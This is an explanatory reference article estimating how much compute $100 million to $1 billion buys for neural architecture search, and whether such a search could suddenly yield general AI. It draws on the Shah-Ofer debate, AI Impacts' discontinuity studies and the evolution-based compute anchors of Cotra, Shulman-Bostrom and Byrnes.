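# Would Hundreds of Millions of Dollars of Architecture Search Quickly Produce General AI?

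## What the claim says, and what the money buys

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A new network starts with random parameters and produces nonsense. During training, a computer gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network predicts well, and language models also gain many other abilities as they learn to predict.

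The architecture of a network is its design: the parts it has and how they connect. Performance also depends on the network's size (the number of parameters), the data it trains on, and the training procedure, including how much each update changes the parameters and what counts as an error. Gains from these other factors are easily credited to architecture. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 from the year before, and it trained on far more text. Both models used nearly the same architecture, a version of the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017.

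Architecture search automates part of the design of a neural network. Researchers define a search space, which is a set of parts and the permitted connections between them. A program picks a candidate design from this space, trains it, tests it and records a score. It then uses the scores so far to pick the next candidates, for instance by making small random changes to the best designs or by training a second network to propose designs that score well. This repeats until the budget runs out. Usually the researchers then train the winning design once more at a larger size, which adds to the cost.

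Researchers measure computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion FLOP, or 1.2e20, where "e20" means "times ten to the twentieth power".

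### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that a single architecture search costing between $100 million and $1 billion would yield general AI within months. The weak form is that spending on this scale would bring general AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. Participants in a 2020 online exchange debated the strong form, starting from an imagined billion-dollar search at a leading AI company. They disagreed mainly over whether such a search could find something far better than anything earlier, cheaper searches had found.

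Different evidence would count against each form. If very large searches keep producing only modest improvements, that would count against the strong form, but the weak form may still be true because modest improvements add up. "Sooner" in the weak form needs a comparison. A company that spends $500 million on architecture search can't spend that money on a larger model or better data, so the search speeds up progress only if it helps more than those alternatives would.

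Both forms also depend on what "general AI" means. Here it means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. An older and looser standard is the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher bar, requiring highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Some forecasters instead define the threshold by its effects, such as an economy whose output doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

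On Turing's standard, the question is close to settled. Language models can already pass ordinary versions of the test, so a search that began now could not be what first produced general AI. On the economic standard, the strong form of the claim fails almost by definition, since even a perfect design would need factories, customers and permits before output could double, and those take longer than months. The remaining dispute is over the definitions between these two.

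The definition also affects how a search could work. A search program can only optimize a score that it can compute after every trial. Error in predicting the next word is one such score, and a computer can measure it in minutes. Nobody has a quick way to measure whether a small experimental network would, once enlarged, do most of the work in an economy.

### From dollars to FLOP

How much searching would the money pay for? A usable conversion comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI of how AI companies divide their computing budgets. They convert FLOP into dollars as follows:

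cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's theoretical top speed. Utilization is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, which is below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For the Nvidia H800, a version of the widely used H100 chip for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. They assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

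This estimate assumes a budget of $500 million, the middle of the range in the claim, and chips that cost $2 an hour and run at 25 percent utilization. Each chip performs 9.89e14 × 0.25 × 3,600, or about 8.9e17, FLOP per hour. That is about 4.5e17 FLOP per dollar, so $500 million buys about 2.2e26 FLOP. At the same rate, $100 million buys about 4.5e25 FLOP and $1 billion buys about 4.5e26.

At $2 an hour, $500 million buys 250 million chip-hours, or about 114,000 chips running for three months. Needing that many chips does not rule out the "within months" in the strong form of the claim. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That site could supply all 250 million chip-hours in about a week.

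At 15 percent utilization and $3.00 an hour, the unfavorable ends of both ranges, the budget buys 9e25 FLOP. At the favorable ends it buys about 4e26. Training with eight bits per number instead of sixteen raises the peak to 1.513e15 and the central result to 3.4e26. But Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to achieve lower utilization than final training runs, because failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs leave chips idle, and an architecture search consists almost entirely of experiments. At 15 percent utilization and $2 an hour, the figure drops to 1.3e26. It could drop much further if the trials include reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, since the same analysis assumes 5 to 20 percent utilization for that kind of training.

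The $2 price also looks low for the end of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the implied rent of an H100 was $2.95 an hour on November 28. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, so $2.95 can replace $2 in the formula with no other change. At that price, $500 million buys 1.5e26 FLOP.

A newer chip does not make the budget sufficient, at least for someone who rents. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.25e15 FLOP per second in the sixteen-bit format, about 2.3 times as fast as the H100. But EconoTimes gives its rent as $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times the H100's $2.95. At that H100 price, the B200 provides more computation per dollar only if it rents for less than about $6.70 an hour. Price indexes differ on whether it does. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a news report in Ukrainian, cites $8.92 from the index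 company Ornn and $6.62 from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Chip and hourly rent | FLOP per dollar | FLOP for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 (the worked example) | 4.5e17 | 2.2e26 |
| H100 at $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 3.8e17 | 1.9e26 |
| H100 at $2.95 | 3.0e17 | 1.5e26 |
| B200 at $6.62 | 3.1e17 | 1.5e26 |
| B200 at $9.52 | 2.1e17 | 1.1e26 |

*All rows assume 25 percent utilization and the sixteen-bit format.*

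This is odd, because newer chips do make computing cheaper for buyers. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, and that it roughly doubled as Blackwell, the B200's generation, came to make up most new spending. Rents have instead depended on how scarce chips are. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and at $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the typical contract then rose from $1.70 that October to $2.35 the following March, and attributes the increase to demand from AI agents and image generators and to a steep rise in memory prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes rents and the prices that customers pay for model output moving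 in opposite directions through 2026.

It is unclear where rents will go next. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, but both B200 indexes that Сизов cites had risen over the three months to early December. This hardly matters here, because every row of the table is within a factor of about two of the others. A fair, slightly generous figure for what $500 million buys is 2e26 FLOP.

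### Many small trials or a few large ones

A search has to divide its compute among trials, and the possible trial sizes span more than five orders of magnitude. A trial of 1e20 FLOP can train a language model with just under a billion parameters. A trial of 1e23 FLOP uses about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP by outside estimates.

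| FLOP per trial | Number of trials | Cost of each | Chip-hours for each | Yes-or-no design choices testable in every combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 | about 2 million | $225 | 112 | 21 |
| 1e23 | about 2,000 | $225,000 | 112,000 | 11 |
| 2e25 | 11 | $45 million | 22 million | 3 |

*Based on the worked example: 2.2e26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour.*

The last column shows how little eleven trials can explore. Testing every combination of three yes-or-no choices takes eight trials, and a fourth choice raises that to sixteen. A real search program uses early results to decide what to try next instead of testing every combination, but that takes rounds, and large trials leave time for hardly any. A trial at the scale of GPT-4 takes about 94 days on 10,000 chips, so eleven in sequence take nearly three years. Running all eleven at once takes three months but needs 110,000 chips, and then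 no trial's results can guide the choice of another. By contrast, a trial of 1e20 FLOP finishes in 14 hours on eight chips.

GPT-4 is no longer a large model. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Three years of growth at that rate turns GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP into 2.5e27, more than ten times the compute that $500 million would buy, so the entire budget would not pay for one trial at the size of the largest current models.

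So the search has to run on small models, and the design that does best at small scale may not be the best at large scale. For example, with made-up numbers, design B might make 5 percent more error than design A at 1e20 FLOP, while each tenfold increase in compute cuts A's error by 11 percent and B's by 12 percent. At 1e23 FLOP, A is still ahead by 1.5 percent. B overtakes it at around 2e24 FLOP, and at the scale of GPT-4, B is better by about 1 percent. A search that ranked the two designs on small trials would choose A, even if it checked that choice with trials a thousand times larger.

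Researchers can guard against this by training each candidate at several small sizes and extending the trend. This helps, but each candidate then needs several trials instead of one. The measurements also have to be precise enough to tell an 11 percent slope from a 12 percent one, even though the same design can score slightly differently from one training run to the next. Extending a trend also works only for abilities that small models show to a measurable degree. If an ability is missing at a billion parameters, the program has to rank designs on a stand-in such as prediction error.

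The usual compromise is to test many designs at small scale and only the best at larger, more realistic scales. If a company spent a third of the $500 million on each of three stages, it could run about 740,000 trials at 1e20 FLOP, retest the best 740 designs at 1e23, and train three finalists at the scale of GPT-4. This works only if the right designs survive the early cuts. In the example above, B loses to A in the first stage and would lose again in the second.

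## Could a larger search produce a sudden jump?

The strong form of the claim requires one expensive search to succeed where every cheaper search fell far short. Two people debated this possibility in the comments on Rohin Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020), the January 2 issue of a newsletter on AI safety research. The issue summarized interviews with four researchers, including Shah, who were fairly optimistic about AI safety and thought a sudden jump in AI capability was unlikely. A commenter who signed as Ofer was less sure that such a jump was unlikely.

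Ofer imagined a leading AI company spending $1 billion on a single architecture search over a slightly new design space. The search finds a complicated architecture, and a model with that architecture turns out to be general AI after a very large training run.

Shah's first objection concerned fragile designs, which stop working if changed even slightly. Many search programs are local, meaning they change a design a little, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. Such a program can find a fragile design only by luck, because similar designs score no better than the rest and so don't guide the search toward it. But if designs similar to the successful one also work, earlier and cheaper searches should have found some of them, and the final success would not be a jump.

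Ofer answered that the climb could happen within a single search. The program might pass through many nearly general designs, and the result would still surprise the world if no model before that search had come close. Ofer thought this especially plausible if nobody had run a search of similar size before, or if the search took a different path through the space of designs from all earlier ones. Local searches often start from random designs, so two runs over the same space can end in very different places, and one of them may be lucky.

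Shah then applied the fragility argument to the researchers. People who develop AI by trial and error are themselves doing a local search among possible projects, so Shah expected them to try a $10 million search and then a $100 million search before a $1 billion one. A company would skip the cheaper searches only if it had a strong reason to think that they would fail and the big one would succeed, and researchers working by trial and error would not have such a reason. Ofer agreed that a $10 million search would probably come first and was willing to suppose that a $100 million search would follow, but saw no reason to assume that the $100 million search would produce something close to general AI.

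They also disagreed about what past trends can predict. Shah pointed out that spending more on architecture search had so far brought small improvements, and asked why the next three or four orders of magnitude should be different. Ofer replied that someone extrapolating from data up to 2011 would have missed the rise of deep learning over the following eight years. Shah answered that the change in 2012 was in how much compute researchers used, so someone extrapolating performance from compute rather than from the date would have done reasonably well.

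That answer helps with the search question because the size of a search is known in advance. A forecaster has to extrapolate from $100 million to $1 billion, whatever the year. The extrapolation would fail if the relation between spending and results changed somewhere in that range, as it does in Ofer's scenario.

### How to measure a jump

The word "sudden" is vague enough for both sides to be right. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that the research group extended until 2020, more exactly measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrives. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

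AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it is at least 100 years ahead. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. The group examined 38 trends and found large, robust discontinuities in 12, produced by ten events. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

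Twelve in 38 overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even among these trends, large, robust jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of data. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs never made a sudden jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

One of the group's cases, AlexNet, bears directly on Ofer's point about deep learning. AlexNet was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label images, and its success set off the deep learning boom. It mislabeled 16.4 percent of the images, while every team in the two previous years had mislabeled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of earlier progress in the raw error rate, four years in its logarithm and six in its reciprocal.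 This supports Shah's view only weakly, because the trend before AlexNet rests on just two years of competition results, and a result on one image test doesn't show whether anyone in 2011 could have foreseen the rest of the decade.

The SS Great Eastern, a civilian steamship, also counts against Shah's assumption that spending rises step by step, because its builders jumped to a size far beyond any earlier ship instead of working up to it gradually. AI Impacts estimates that it was around 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size, based on Royal Navy warships. That estimate falls to 11 to 13 years if the earlier growth was hyperbolic, with a growth rate that itself kept rising, rather than exponential.

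Measuring in years also makes a discontinuity harder to achieve in a field that is already moving fast. The compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. If ability keeps pace with it, ten years of progress corresponds to about a ten-millionfold increase in compute. An architecture that needed a hundred times less compute than any other would then count as a jump of less than three years. If general AI was only a few years away anyway, the strong form of the claim could therefore come true without even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. For a search, a more useful measure is how far the result exceeds what a slightly cheaper search had found.

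Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the metric. Shah expected a fairly abrupt rise in the number of tasks at which AI beats people, because most tasks draw on the same few underlying abilities and need them at nearly human level. Those abilities could improve smoothly throughout.

### What ten times the money buys

A $1 billion search can test up to ten times as many designs as a $100 million search, or designs up to ten times as large, or some mixture. Shah noted that if the larger search picks designs at random, it has at most ten times the chance of finding general AI. Shah also gave a simple model of how much better the larger search's best design would be.

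Suppose that the quality of a random design is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If a search draws n designs, they divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same length on average. The best design lies one gap below the top, so its expected quality is

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

For 100 designs that is 0.990, and for 1,000 it is 0.999. Ten times the money buys an improvement of 0.009.

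This result depends heavily on the distribution. The uniform distribution favors Shah's argument because it has a maximum score that even a small search nearly reaches. Shah said that in reality there would be more poor designs and fewer good ones, but expected evolutionary and similar methods to make up for that. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has no maximum, but very good designs become rare quickly. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a fraction 1/x² of designs score above x, so doubling the score makes a design only four times as rare.

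| Distribution of quality | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 1,000 | Gain from ten times the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Normal | 2.5 standard deviations above average | 3.2 standard deviations above average | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 17.7 | 56.1 | 3.2 times the score |

With the normal distribution, the gain shrinks further as searches grow. At 1e20 FLOP per trial, $100 million pays for about 450,000 trials and $1 billion for about 4.5 million. The expected best result rises from about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean to about 5.2.

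Ofer's argument depends on design scores following the Pareto distribution. Under that distribution, each tenfold increase in the number of draws multiplies the expected best score by about 3.2, however large the search already is. Luck also matters a great deal. About one time in eleven, the best design from a search with ten times as many draws scores at least ten times as high as the best from the smaller search.

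Only experiments can show which distribution real architectures follow, and the result depends on how performance is measured. The error in predicting the next word cannot fall below a certain minimum, so a search that ranks designs by it will seem to reach a limit. The same designs ranked by how much compute they save might have a long tail. AI Impacts found a mild version of this problem with AlexNet, where expressing the same error rate in three ways gave jumps of three different sizes. None of these scores measures generality, and a small fall in prediction error could in principle bring a large gain in what a model can do.

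The extra money could instead go into larger trials. Shah acknowledged that bigger models might be hugely more intelligent but thought this did not fit experience with machine learning up to that point. Larger trials could also help because small ones can rank designs wrongly, so a $1 billion search might succeed with an architecture that the $100 million search had tested and rejected.

### Rare successes and near misses

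Ofer did not accept the model of random draws, because search programs use evolutionary methods or reinforcement learning. Ofer also objected that a design can be hard to find without being fragile. General architectures might tolerate small changes but make up only one in 10 billion of the designs a search might end with. Even thousands of searches would then probably miss them, and running ten times as many would make success almost ten times as likely.

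Shah replied that almost-general architectures would be more common, say one in a billion, so a search would probably find one of those first. If a $1 billion search could find general AI, a $100 million search should have been able to find something slightly worse.

How much more common would near misses have to be? Neither of them worked this out, so the calculation here is this reference's own. Assume that every trial is an independent draw, that both searches draw from the same designs, and that a $1 billion search expects to find one general architecture. It then has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. A $100 million search makes a tenth as many draws. If near misses are k times as common as successes, it expects k/10 of them, and

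chance that the $100 million search finds no near miss = e^(−k/10)

The last column of the table gives the chance of the full surprise, in which the $100 million search finds neither a near miss nor a success and the $1 billion search then succeeds.

| Near misses per success (k) | Near misses expected for $100 million | Chance of finding none | Chance of the full surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 52% |
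| 10 | 1 | 37% | 21% |
| 30 | 3 | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 100 | practically zero | practically zero |

In Shah's own illustration, one in a billion designs is a near miss and one in 10 billion is fully general, so near misses are ten times as common. At that ratio, more than a third of the time the $100 million search finds nothing, which gives little reassurance against a sudden jump. But Shah argued that the true ratio would be far higher. If an architecture has a thousand settings with ten options each, and exactly one combination is best, then only one design in 10^1000 is the best. Shah expected almost-general designs to be several orders of magnitude more common than that.

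Counting the designs close to the best one supports this, provided that getting one setting wrong out of a thousand leaves a design nearly as good. 9,000 designs differ from the best in exactly one setting, and about 40 million differ in two. Near misses would therefore outnumber successes by at least 9,000 to one, and a $100 million search with any real chance of success would find many of them.

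The example also gives reason to doubt that $1 billion is a special amount. No search could find one particular design among 10^1000 by drawing at random. But if each setting affects the score independently, a program can try the ten options for each setting in turn and keep the best, which takes about 9,000 trials. At $225 a trial, that costs about $2 million. A cheap search can therefore find the best design if scores vary smoothly from one design to the next, but no affordable search can if the best design is completely fragile. A $1 billion search would succeed where a $100 million search fails only if the difficulty fell within a fairly narrow range between those extremes.

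Ofer's last argument was that when a search is local, only some near misses can serve as a warning. The quality of designs can be pictured as a landscape, with general AI at the top of one hill. A search that reaches the slopes of that hill keeps climbing to the top, so the nearly general designs on the slopes would never be the final result of a failed search. A smaller search that failed would never have found the hill, and its best design might be nowhere close to general AI. Only near misses on other hills, where a search gets stuck, could give a warning.

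If there are no such dead ends, the chance of the full surprise in the calculation above rises to 57 percent. Shah agreed that dead ends were the right thing to count but still expected the $100 million search to end up at some of them. The discussion stopped there, and argument alone probably couldn't have settled the disagreement, because neither of them knew how many architectures are dead ends.

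For the jump to be likely, Ofer has to assume that dead-end near misses are at most about ten times as common as successes, or else that the smaller search fails to recognize the near misses it finds. Ofer also has to assume that successes turn up about once per billion dollars of searching. The calculation grants this strong assumption, but if successes turn up once per trillion dollars, the $1 billion search has only a 0.1 percent chance of finding one.

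Shah has to assume that near misses are at least thirty times as common as successes, that they look good in small trials, and that somebody runs the $100 million search. The last two assumptions are less secure than the first. Small trials may not reveal a nearly general design. The warning might also be short, since the larger search would come only about 17 months after the $100 million one if search budgets grew as fast as frontier training compute.

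The starting point has also changed since 2020. Shah could then describe AI systems as far below human ability, so a search that produced general AI would have had to make a long jump. Companies have since met Turing's looser standard without a single giant search. If a search that began today found general AI, it would be improving on systems that are already close to general AI by that standard, so success is easier to imagine but could no longer be a jump from nothing.

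### Whether general AI would bring explosive growth

A search could produce a surprising result without causing a sudden jump in economic growth. Shah's test for a sudden transition was whether world output would double within one year before it had completed a doubling over four years. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes a similar standard from Paul Christiano, another of the four researchers in the newsletter. He expects AI that can raise growth to 50 percent a year to come before AI that can raise it to 100 percent, probably by years.

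General AI could arrive suddenly and still fail Shah's test. Shah argued that a human-level system should make progress in AI research at about the speed people do. Each improvement would make the system a better researcher, so progress would speed up, but gradually. Ofer doubted that "human-level" described anything real. The first trained model to pass a strong Turing test might already be far beyond people in other respects, and then its research might go much faster than ours.

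AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) reviews several arguments for a sudden jump and finds none convincing, though it treats the question as open. On self-improvement, it notes that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world. That is a reason to ask for evidence about this particular loop, but it doesn't show that the loop would be slow, and a quantitative model of AI research could change the answer.

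According to the same analysis, a company that could afford the search could afterward use the same computers to run a very large number of copies of the resulting model. Searching for a design takes more compute than training one model, and training takes far more than running it. As a rough illustration, the 114,000 chips that $500 million rents for three months could produce some 14 million tokens a second from a model with a trillion parameters, assuming 25 percent utilization and about two FLOP per parameter per token. That is enough to run 1.4 million copies at once, at ten tokens a second each.

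AI Impacts replies that every software company can copy its programs cheaply, and that this rarely causes a jump because each copy replaces a slightly worse program that was already running. For example, a million copies of a new audio player change very little. Copying a program that does research a million times would change a lot if the best earlier software could not do research at all, but much less if the same chips had been running almost equally good programs the month before.

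## Estimates that treat evolution as the search

Shah and Ofer could not settle how rare general architectures are, partly because neither had an example of a search that had found one. Evolution is such a search. Over hundreds of millions of years, it varied animals' nervous systems, favored the animals that left more offspring, and produced the human brain, without anyone steering it toward intelligence. A search on computers that did as much computation as all those nervous systems should therefore have a fair chance of finding general intelligence too, and a search that people steer should need less. If this is right, evolution's total computation is an upper limit on what a search would need.

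Evolution is fairly similar to architecture search. A genome specifies the design of a nervous system, the animal's life is the training run, and the number of its offspring is the score.

### Evolution's total computation

Cotra (2020) made the best-known estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, using biology in six ways to guess how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI here means roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent, which is a stricter standard than doing most of the intellectual work that people do.

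Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra starts counting when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16. She then estimates how much computation all nervous systems do at a typical moment. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes, a group of small worms, are alive at any time. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra assumes that each worm does the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP per second. With 1e21 worms, the total is

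1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

Including human brains hardly changes this total. At Cotra's figure of 1e15 FLOP per second for a human brain, 7 billion people perform about 7e24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms. There were also no people for nearly all of those 600 million years.

Cotra writes that she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly. Ahuja and Schmidt spent two months revisiting the estimate in 2023 and arrived at an upper bound of 2e40 FLOP, a fifth of her figure.

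Shulman and Bostrom had earlier counted neurons instead of animals in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They assumed that 1e25 neurons are alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of them in one year. They estimated 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP per second, depending on how much detail the simulation of each neuron needs, or 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP over the year. The low end looks like a slip, since multiplying their own inputs gives 1e34 FLOP per second, or 3e41 FLOP in total. With that correction, Cotra's figure would fall just below their range.

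At about 4.5e17 FLOP per dollar, 1e41 FLOP costs about 2e23 dollars. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so this is roughly two billion years of output.

Cheaper chips would not close the gap soon. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49 percent a year, the price of 1e41 FLOP would fall to $500 million in about 85 years. The trend can't last that long with ordinary computers, because physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3e-21 joules at room temperature. Even if each FLOP erased only one bit (real ones erase many more), 1e41 FLOP would take about 8e13 kilowatt-hours. That is more than twice the electricity the world generates in a year, and at five cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost $4 trillion.

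A budget of $500 million buys about 2e26 FLOP. For the claim to be true, the search would therefore have to succeed with about 15 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution.

### Why a search might need far less

Evolution did not select directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal may use more energy or take longer to mature, and that cleverness helps little if the animal will probably die young. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those that immune systems and parasites kept evolving in response to each other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always killed their carriers. A programmer could avoid all of this by scoring each candidate directly on tests of intelligence that gradually get harder.

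Cotra adds that the number of animals alive depends on how many their habitat can feed, and that this is probably far more animals than an efficient search would use. The score is also noisy, because a well-designed animal can still die in a flood.

Another advantage of modern training is gradient descent, which calculates for every parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, whereas evolution's only feedback is which animals reproduced. A single pass gives a network with a billion parameters a billion separate corrections, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Each trial therefore takes much less computation than evolving the same behavior would. Gradient descent helps less with choosing the architecture, because many search programs still do that by trial and error.

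AI systems already show that it is possible to use far less compute than evolution did. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. At Cotra's estimate of 1e25 FLOP per second, evolution did that much in a hundredth of a second. GPT-4's training equals about two seconds of evolution, and a run of 2.5e27 FLOP, about the size that the trend in training compute implies for 2026, equals about four minutes. The comparison makes language models look more efficient than they are, though, because they learn from text that people wrote, a product of evolution that evolution itself did not start with.

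Nobody knows how much all this saves. Shulman and Bostrom thought it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and found no good basis for choosing among them. Applied to Cotra's total, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude would bring the cost of the search down to about $2 quintillion, 10 to about $22 trillion, and 25 to two cents. The claim needs a saving of 15, which falls within this range, so the evolution estimate doesn't rule the claim out but gives little reason to believe it.

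### Why evolution's total may be too low

Evolution took place in a world that already existed and that animals could learn from, but a search on computers has to simulate such a world or find a substitute. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simulation accurate down to the smallest particles would take an infeasible amount of computation, and that testing candidates in real robots could take millions of years. They doubt that either is necessary, because an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

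A cruder simulation might be feasible. If the environment gets as much computation as Cotra allows for all the nervous systems, the total only doubles, and each square meter of the Earth's surface gets about 2e10 FLOP per second. A square ten meters on a side would get 2e12 FLOP per second, about what a modest graphics card provides for a video game. That might be enough to simulate the environment of large animals. But each square meter would hold about two million worms on average, and a world detailed enough for every worm could need much more computation.

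Cotra says the estimate may also leave out the effects of DNA. For the simplest early animals, simulating those effects might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. Overall, she put the chance that evolution's total computation would not be enough at about 10 percent, and considered 25 percent defensible too.

A deeper problem is that Earth may have been lucky. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like ours, a search that repeated evolution would need about a million attempts on average, or 1e47 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom consider a far more extreme case, with one success in 10^1000 planets. People on the lucky planet would see just what we see, because every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet (an observation selection effect).

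Whether our existence is any evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand are. Someone who knows this learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. They were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence favors the outcome with more people. That makes tails a hundred times as likely before they learn their room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails end up equally likely.

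Under self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about how hard it was. Adding self-indication makes it far more probable that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. This would restore the upper limit almost regardless of what biologists find, and Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to that.

Animals outside our line of descent provide better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. None of this had to happen for people to exist, so the selection effect can't explain it. These cases suggest that a simple worm can evolve into a clever animal without extraordinary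 luck.

But the same evidence doesn't cover two steps. These animals all inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, so the origin of nervous systems may have been a fluke. The step from clever animals to human intelligence happened only once, although Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to take it may have prevented others from following. Language models now do many things that only people could do before, which makes it less likely that this last step is extraordinarily hard, though again they learned from human writing.

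### Learning in a single lifetime

Once evolution had found the human brain, each new brain could learn with far less computation than the search had taken. Cotra also estimated how much computation one person's brain does while growing up. At 1e15 FLOP per second for 1 billion seconds (about 32 years), the total is 1e24 FLOP, which costs about $2.2 million on rented chips.

Cotra did not expect an AI system to learn so efficiently. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play. She therefore set the median for this estimate about a thousand times higher, at 1e27 FLOP or $2.2 billion, and gave it a weight of 5 percent, compared with 10 percent for her estimate based on evolution.

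Her main doubt was that several companies could already have paid for a run near the low end of this estimate, and none had produced a transformative system. Later evidence supports that doubt. Judging by the trend in training compute, the largest runs have now passed 1e27 FLOP, while world economic growth is still far below 30 percent. This does not refute the estimate, because half its probability lay above the median and new technology takes time to affect growth.

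Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, argues that training could be much cheaper than Cotra thought. He assumes that human intelligence depends on a particular learning algorithm, very different from those used in deep learning, which people could understand but have not yet discovered. He says that he does not fully believe this but is working out what would follow. If it were true, companies would have failed to build general AI simply because nobody knew the algorithm, and the large amount of data that today's networks need would be little guide to how much the algorithm needs. Byrnes thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that, once researchers understood the algorithm, a full training run would cost less than $10 million.

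Byrnes also argues that multiplying by a thousand counts the inefficiency of computers twice. The figure of 1e15 FLOP per second is already an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate a brain. By his calculation, such a computer would draw about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts. Another factor of a thousand would raise that to 200 megawatts without justification.

He expects the true factor to be well below one, because running an algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating the cells that carry it out. For example, some animals have circuits of neurons that fire in a repeating rhythm. Simulating 30 such neurons and their connections takes a lot of arithmetic, but one line of code that computes a sine wave could produce the same rhythm.

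On this view, $500 million is plenty. Byrnes expects researchers to need only one or two full-length runs plus many smaller studies. Two runs at $10 million each would leave $480 million, enough for about two million trials of 1e20 FLOP.

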